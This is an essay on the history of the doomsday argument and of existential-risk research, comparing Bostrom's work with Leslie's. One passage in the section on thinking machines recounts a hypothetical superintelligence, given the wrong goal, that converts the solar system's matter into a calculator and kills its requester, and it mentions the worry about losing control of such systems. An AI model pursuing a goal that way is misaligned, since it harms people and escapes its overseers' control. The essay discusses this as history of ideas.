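Thought experiments with counterintuitive conclusions gave Bostrom a reason to revise the self-sampling assumption. In one, Adam and Eve know that if Eve conceives, they will have billions of descendants. Under self-sampling, they are very unlikely to be among the first of so many humans, so they needn't worry about pregnancy. Adam can even resolve to have a child unless a wounded deer walks past, and then expect the deer to appear. Leslie was willing to accept such conclusions, but Bostrom wanted a theory that avoided them. By 2000 he had one that didn't lead to the doomsday argument, as the abstract of his thesis shows.

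Bostrom started from the fact that you can be unsure what time it is as well as who you are. Suppose the only observer who ever exists spends two hours in one room and one hour in another, and has amnesia that prevents him from knowing how long he has been awake. At any moment, he should be two-thirds confident that he is in the first room. Bostrom generalised this into the strong self-sampling assumption, which says that one should reason as if one's present observer-moment, a brief time-segment of an observer, were a random sample from all the observer-moments in its reference class.

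Bostrom's case that the doomsday argument is inconclusive depends on allowing different observer-moments to have different reference classes. Sampling moments instead of people doesn't by itself weaken the argument, and a forum post, *Doomsday Argument with Strong Self-Sampling Assumption*, argues that it makes the argument much sharper.

Bostrom tests this on Incubator, in which a machine tosses a coin. On tails it creates one black-bearded man, and on heads it creates one black-bearded man and one white-bearded man. Each man spends an hour in the dark and an hour with the lights on. If each hour counts as one observer-moment, there are four observer-moments on heads and two on tails. If all of these moments belong to one reference class, a moment of knowing that your beard is black is one of four on heads and one of two on tails. For a man who knows his beard is black, the probability of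 tails is then 2/3, as it was under the original assumption.

Suppose instead that the moments of knowing that your beard is black form a class of their own. Everyone in that class has the same evidence whichever way the coin landed, so:

P(Tails | black beard) = (1/2 × 1) ÷ (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/2

In the dark, the probability of tails is also 1/2, so Bostrom hasn't brought back the self-indication assumption.

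But Bostrom had earlier argued that a black beard must favour tails, because a white one would have ruled tails out. That argument assumes that a man who sees his beard knows everything he knew before, plus its colour. Bostrom now replies that the man has also lost some knowledge. In the dark, he knew that his present moment was one in which he did not know his beard's colour, and this is no longer true. If his reference class has changed as well, the conditional probabilities he worked out in the dark no longer apply.

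This can cost the man money. In the dark, he should be willing to pay up to 67 cents for a ticket that is worth a dollar on tails, provided he gets his money back if his beard is white. When he sees that his beard is black, he should be willing to sell the ticket for 50 cents. A bookmaker who knows no more than he does can then make 17 cents from him however the coin landed.

If we accept that price, the doomsday conclusion no longer follows automatically:

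1. Your birth rank is much less probable on the hypothesis of 200 trillion humans only if people in the far future belong in your reference class.
2. Their observer-moments may differ from yours in relevant ways. Bostrom mentions different beliefs and concerns, and minds that run on different hardware.
3. Suppose you therefore include only the first 200 billion people, and each has the same number of observer-moments. Your rank then has a probability of 1 in 200 billion on both hypotheses.
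4. The evidence favours neither hypothesis, so the probability of the smaller total stays at 5 per cent instead of rising to 98.

Leslie's isolation chamber doesn't restore the probability shift, because someone who doesn't know their birth rank is in a different state from you and may have a different reference class. Bostrom had found another weakness in that step. There are many ways of not knowing your birth rank, and the argument needs one in which you still know everything else that bears on the risk of extinction. He tried imagining that humanity is one of a million species, so that you don't know your rank among all observers. But you would still know that you were about the 60 billionth human, and could account for this in your initial probabilities.

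### How much freedom is too much?

Bostrom limits the choice of reference class, which addresses the obvious objection that people could pick whichever class gives them the answer they like. A class can't consist only of observer-moments that you couldn't tell apart from your own. Suppose there are three people and two equally likely theories about them. On the first theory, two have black beards and one has a white beard, and on the second, the numbers are reversed. If you have a black beard, the first theory should have a probability of 2/3. The narrowest class leaves it at 1/2, because everyone in that class has a black beard on either theory. That class would also prevent astronomers from testing theories of a cosmos so big that every possible observation is made by some freak observer.

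Within these limits, Bostrom expects the choice of reference class to remain partly subjective, like the choice of prior probabilities, on which reasonable people can also differ to some extent. He considers an inference more scientific the more reference classes it works for. The case against Boltzmann's theory of our orderly region works for almost any reasonable class, while the doomsday argument needs one that includes people very unlike us.

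This is a good reason not to find the doomsday argument compelling, but it doesn't refute the argument. Someone who prefers the widest class can keep it and accept the consequences, as Leslie did with Adam and Eve. Choosing a narrower class partly to avoid conclusions one dislikes is also somewhat circular, and Bostrom admits that he has no exact definition of a relevant difference between observer-moments. But he avoids the inconsistency he found in Leslie, whose method lets one person at one time use several classes for the same prediction. Bostrom lets the class vary between people, or between moments in one person's life, but each calculation uses only one.

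In 2002, Bostrom judged the argument shaky, especially in its more ambitious versions. It is stronger against the hypothesis that vast numbers of people much like us will exist than against the survival of humanity in any form. Our descendants might also change so much that they no longer belong in our reference class, in which case a low birth rank could be evidence of that change instead of extinction. These objections don't identify a simple mistake in the argument, and in a 2008 article, *The Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom still maintained that nobody had found one.

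Leslie continued to accept the doomsday argument. In *The risk that humans will soon be extinct* (2010), he grants that how to apply the principle behind it is controversial, but concludes that our chances of colonising the galaxy can't be high. On Bostrom's theory, this follows only if the colonists' minds would be enough like ours for them to share our reference class.

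## What Bostrom's paper on existential risks took from Leslie

Leslie's survey of threats in *The End of the World* is useful even to someone who doubts the doomsday argument, as Bostrom did by 2002. *Existential Risks* cites Leslie's book six times, more than any other work except *Engines of Creation*, Eric Drexler's 1986 book on nanotechnology, which it also cites six times.

### Leslie's survey and his estimate

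Leslie sorts the threats by how well people recognise them. The electrical engineer Ronald Bracewell lists them all in *Apocalypse sooner or later* (Times Higher Education, 1996), his review of the book. The seven well-recognised risks are nuclear, biological and chemical warfare, destruction of the ozone layer, the greenhouse effect, pollution and disease. People often overlook another sixteen natural or man-made risks, from nearby supernovas to an unwillingness to rear children. Leslie also includes risks from religion and philosophy, such as negative utilitarianism, an ethics concerned only with reducing suffering, which might favour a world with nobody in it.

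Isaac Asimov published a book-length survey of potential catastrophes in 1979, so Leslie's *The End of the World* (1996) was probably not the first comprehensive one, although its publisher billed it that way. Reilly (1998), in *The Long View*, found most of Leslie's survey derivative and complained that he piled up scenarios without much attention to order or plausibility. A derivative survey can still be useful to later writers on the subject.

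Leslie gave more than one figure for the overall risk. In his February 1996 article for Times Higher Education, he wrote that he had first put the chance of extinction within five centuries at about 5 per cent, and that the doomsday argument had moved him to 40 per cent. He was more hopeful in the book, where Bracewell quotes him as putting the chance of surviving the next five centuries at "perhaps as high as 70 per cent", which leaves a 30 per cent risk. Smith (1998), in *John Leslie, The End Of The World*, reports that Leslie said he would have gone above 30 per cent if he hadn't thought the universe might well be indeterministic. That possibility lowered his estimate considerably, since Bostrom's worked example also starts from 5 per cent and ends at 98.

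Bracewell objected that Leslie never combined the probabilities of the separate threats. Leslie's excuse was that the total risk can't exceed 100 per cent, which is true but doesn't prevent the calculation. Ten independent risks of 10 per cent each add up to 100 per cent, but the chance that at least one happens is about 65 per cent. Still, Leslie had no firm number for most of the threats, so combining them would mainly have made a guess look precise.

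### What Bostrom used the book for

Three of Bostrom's six citations of Leslie support factual claims. Bostrom repeats President Kennedy's reported estimate that the chance of nuclear war was at one point "somewhere between one out of three and even", and cites Leslie's second chapter as a further source. He takes from Leslie the figure of about two thousand tons for the world's plutonium, about ten times the amount in warheads. He also cites Leslie for the claim that the Earth has had at least five mass extinctions, and perhaps well over a dozen.

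In the other three citations, Bostrom refers readers to Leslie for longer discussions of several extinction scenarios, the ethics of extinction and the doomsday argument. So he used the book largely as a reference work. His own argument doesn't depend on any of these citations, but they pointed readers to the best guide they had to the older threats.

Two other passages in Bostrom's paper resemble Leslie's work, though Bostrom doesn't attribute them to him. In his 1996 article, Leslie asked how lucky we are that AIDS doesn't spread by coughing. Bostrom begins his entry on natural disease by asking what would happen if AIDS were as contagious as the common cold. Both men also doubt the popular reassurance that if collisions in particle accelerators could destroy the Earth, cosmic rays would already have done so. Bostrom may have had Leslie in mind in either passage, but plenty of people must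 have had the same thought about AIDS in the 1990s, and he cites physicists on accelerators.

The precautions Leslie and Bostrom recommend are also weak evidence of borrowing. In *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom credits Leslie with recommending nuclear disarmament and early warning of meteors. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom suggests more money for organisations that map threatening asteroids and comets, and names two that already existed. He says reducing the risk of nuclear war is a well-recognised priority and that he has nothing to add.

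Bostrom's more distinctive proposals concern future technology. He recommends "differential technological development", which means delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. He also argues that states should be ready, as a last resort, to use force against a country that refuses to regulate an exceptionally dangerous technology.

### A category wider than extinction

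Bostrom classifies risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. Car theft, for example, is personal and endurable, while genocide is local and terminal. An existential risk is global and terminal. He defines it as one where an adverse outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

Bostrom's category differs from Leslie's list in more than name. Bostrom gives the thinning of the ozone layer as an example of a global risk that we could endure. Leslie had been far more worried about it, because we can't put sunburn cream on plants and animals, and he feared for the ocean plankton on which much other life depends.

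The larger departure is the second half of the definition. Humanity's potential, for Bostrom, includes becoming "posthuman", by which he means a society of beings with much greater abilities and much longer lives than ours. He distinguishes four kinds of existential disaster:

- **Bangs:** intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster, whether accidental or deliberate.
- **Crunches:** human life continues, but something permanently prevents it from becoming posthuman. For example, civilisation might collapse after using up the resources needed to rebuild it.
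- **Shrieks:** a posthuman world comes about but achieves only a narrow part of what is possible and desirable, perhaps because one mind or a small group has seized control.
- **Whimpers:** a posthuman civilisation gradually and irreversibly loses almost everything we value, for instance because evolution favours beings that spend nothing on play or other unproductive activities.

The names come from T. S. Eliot's poem *The Hollow Men* and the title of a book on general relativity by the philosopher John Earman.

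Most of this falls outside a survey of ways humanity could die out. Bostrom would call it a crunch if people lived contentedly for a million years at today's level of technology, even though humanity would have avoided extinction. That is a strong value judgement, and it comes from transhumanism rather than from Leslie. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of existential risk research, Beard and Torres (2024) point out that most people don't share the transhumanist goals behind this early work. But the definition doesn't depend entirely on those goals, since someone with no wish to become posthuman could still agree that a permanent worldwide tyranny would be a disaster comparable to extinction.

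### Nanotechnology and thinking machines

Bostrom ranks the bangs roughly by how likely he thinks they are to cause extinction, and offers the order mainly as a basis for discussion. Ten of the eleven have a counterpart in Leslie's survey:

| Bostrom's ranking | Counterpart in Leslie's survey |
|---|---|
| 1. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology | Disaster from nanotechnology |
| 2. Nuclear holocaust | Nuclear war |
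| 3. Shutdown of a simulation we live in | None |
| 4. Badly programmed superintelligence | Disasters connected with computers |
| 5. Genetically engineered biological agent | Biological warfare; disaster from genetic engineering |
| 6. Accidental misuse of nanotechnology | Disaster from nanotechnology |
| 7. Something unforeseen | "Something-we-know-not-what" |
| 8. Physics disasters | A new big bang in the laboratory; an all-destroying phase transition |
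| 9. Naturally occurring disease | Disease |
| 10. Asteroid or comet impact | Hits by asteroids and comets |
| 11. Runaway global warming | Greenhouse effect |

The overlap is large, though many of these threats were familiar by 2002. Bostrom differs from Leslie more in how seriously he takes each threat than in which threats he lists. He leaves out supernovas, supervolcanoes, air pollution and falling fertility as too unlikely to wipe out humanity. He puts runaway warming last and hopes that technology will counteract it in time. Leslie had warned that rising temperatures could release huge amounts of methane, which would cause more warming and release still more methane.

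Leslie described a nanotechnology accident, the "grey goo calamity", in which tiny machines make more and more copies of themselves, but he thought it was probably two or three centuries away. Bostrom considers such an accident fairly easy to prevent, for instance by making the machines depend on a chemical that doesn't occur in the wild. He worries more about someone releasing them on purpose. He thinks a destructive replicator would be easier to build than a defence against one, and that the technology would be hard to control because it needs neither rare isotopes nor large factories. Rival states might also have strong incentives to strike first.

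Leslie thought computers were the main threat in the near future. They helped control nuclear weapons, and information systems that depended on computers might fail catastrophically. He also reported that several people working on artificial intelligence thought it might be good if computers replaced all humans. He called this bad philosophy because the computers might not be conscious.

In Bostrom's scenario the replacement is unintended, because the makers of a superintelligence give it the wrong goal by mistake. They ask it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. Beard and Torres think this echoes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher whose work Bostrom cites at this point. Moynihan (2020), in *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction*, attributes a very similar example to the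 computer scientist Marvin Minsky in 2000. Bostrom still wanted superintelligence to arrive early, because it could help us deal with the other dangers, such as nanotechnology.

Leslie emphasized computers, while Bostrom ranked nanotechnology first. Leslie's emphasis has aged better, although he was judging which threat would come soonest and Bostrom was judging which was most likely to kill everyone. In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) gives artificial intelligence and engineered biology as examples of threatening new technologies. But Bostrom's account of how a machine could kill us is closer than Leslie's to the current worry that people will lose control of a highly capable system whose goals don't match theirs.

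Bostrom relied on writers other than Leslie for his account of future technology. Drexler was his main source on nanotechnology. The roboticist Hans Moravec supplied much of the background on computing power and machine intelligence. The economist Robin Hanson wrote or co-wrote eight of the 104 works in the reference list, on subjects including copying human minds into computers and the race to colonise space. Bostrom also cites *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a *Wired* article by the computer scientist Bill Joy, who wanted to limit research into the most dangerous technologies. Bostrom thanks Joy for discussions.

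### Estimating the risk without the doomsday argument

To estimate the total risk, Bostrom supplements direct assessments of each threat with general arguments that don't depend on guessing how particular technologies will develop. He mentions the doomsday argument among them, but declines to use it because he thinks our situation doesn't meet some of the conditions for applying it.

Bostrom has more hope of learning about existential risk from the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens. If life often arose on planets like ours and went on to colonise space, we should probably have noticed. So at least one step on the way, which Hanson calls the Great Filter, must be extremely improbable. If we haven't already passed it, it lies ahead, and perhaps almost every civilisation destroys itself once it has the technology.

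But several steps in our own past could be the improbable one, such as the appearance of the first self-copying molecules. Bostrom therefore concludes that we can't yet learn much from the paradox. We could learn more from it if we found life that had evolved independently on another planet, especially complex life. That would be bad news, because the early steps would then look easier and the filter would be more likely to lie ahead of us.

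Bostrom's own simulation argument is more pessimistic. He argues that anyone who doesn't believe they are living in a computer simulation must accept either that we are almost certain never to become posthuman, or that almost no posthuman civilisation contains individuals who run large numbers of simulations of their ancestors. The second possibility needn't be a disaster, but it rules out many futures in which free people with human-like motives have vast resources.

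Bostrom also warns against taking comfort from life's survival on Earth so far, since observers could only find themselves on a planet where life had survived. How much this weakens the evidence from our survival depends on the choice of reference class, a problem Leslie had thought might not matter much.

Bostrom concludes that setting the probability of existential disaster below 25 per cent "would be misguided", and that the best estimate may be considerably higher. Leslie put the risk at only 5 per cent before applying the doomsday argument, which raised it to 30 per cent. Bostrom doesn't use that argument, so on the direct evidence he seems much more pessimistic than Leslie. Part of the gap arises because Leslie estimated the risk of extinction within five centuries, while Bostrom set no time limit and included disasters that leave people alive. Bostrom's figure is also a subjective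 opinion, and he gives no calculation for it.

### Why extinction would be bad

Reilly thought the ethics was by far the most valuable part of Leslie's book. Leslie argued that our survival might require a deliberate decision by political leaders, and that the dominant ethical theories gave them no reason to make it. He complained that many philosophers treated ethics as a way of reducing conflicts between people, if any people exist. On such a view, people who never exist have no right to be born, so nobody wrongs them by letting humanity die out. Leslie also criticised John Rawls's theory of justice as fairness. It requires us to treat people fairly, but Leslie thought it didn't imply that a large population is better than none.

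Tännsjö (1997), in *Doom soon?*, sympathised with the main argument of Leslie's book but said that Leslie had neglected the repugnant conclusion, a well-known problem for anyone who thinks that adding happy people makes the world better. On that view, a big enough population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent. Leslie needed an answer if he valued survival for the number of happy lives it would allow. He could avoid the problem by claiming only that a world with people living good lives is better than an empty one.

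Bostrom mostly assumes the ethical claims that Leslie tried to prove. He says his definition of a bang presupposes that being alive isn't worse than not existing, and refers readers to Leslie's fourth chapter for more on the ethics. In the journal version of *Existential Risks*, he says the harm is greater still if we count the welfare of future generations, by an amount that depends on how much we discount future benefits. Beard and Torres trace his outlook partly to total utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest possible sum of well-being. That fits his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* better than *Existential Risks*, where he commits to less.

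Bostrom's practical advice is a rule of thumb he calls maxipok: "Maximize the probability of an okay outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential disaster. He contrasts it with maximin, the rule of choosing the action whose worst possible outcome is best. Since we can never completely rule out extinction, following maximin would mean enjoying ourselves now as if extinction were certain, instead of trying to improve our chances.

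Leslie and Bostrom therefore address different ethical questions. Leslie tries to persuade philosophers that we have a duty to keep humankind in existence, while Bostrom tells people who already care about humanity's future how to set their priorities. Maxipok also covers more than Leslie's duty, because it includes avoiding crunches and shrieks even if humanity would survive them.

### Leslie's place in the history of the idea

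Others had made a moral case against extinction before Leslie. Moynihan's timeline includes Jonathan Schell, who stressed in 1982 that nuclear war could deprive humanity of its entire future, and the philosopher Derek Parfit, whose 1984 book helped explain why total extinction would be uniquely bad. Moynihan calls *The End of the World* a "landmark text", but for its study of the doomsday argument, which Bostrom declined to apply in *Existential Risks*.

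Beard and Torres name Leslie and the cosmologist Martin Rees as the most notable contributors to the field's foundation besides Bostrom, but they date it as a unified field from Bostrom's 2002 paper. They say that earlier work tended to focus on specific catastrophes, whereas Bostrom treated existential risk as a whole. This describes the scientists who warned about nuclear winter better than it describes Leslie, who had already surveyed more than twenty threats and estimated their combined risk. Their claim that Bostrom shifted attention from extinction to the loss of humanity's potential is better supported. They also observe that Bostrom and Leslie both classify risks by their causes, but they think existential risk researchers largely inherited this method from earlier scientists.
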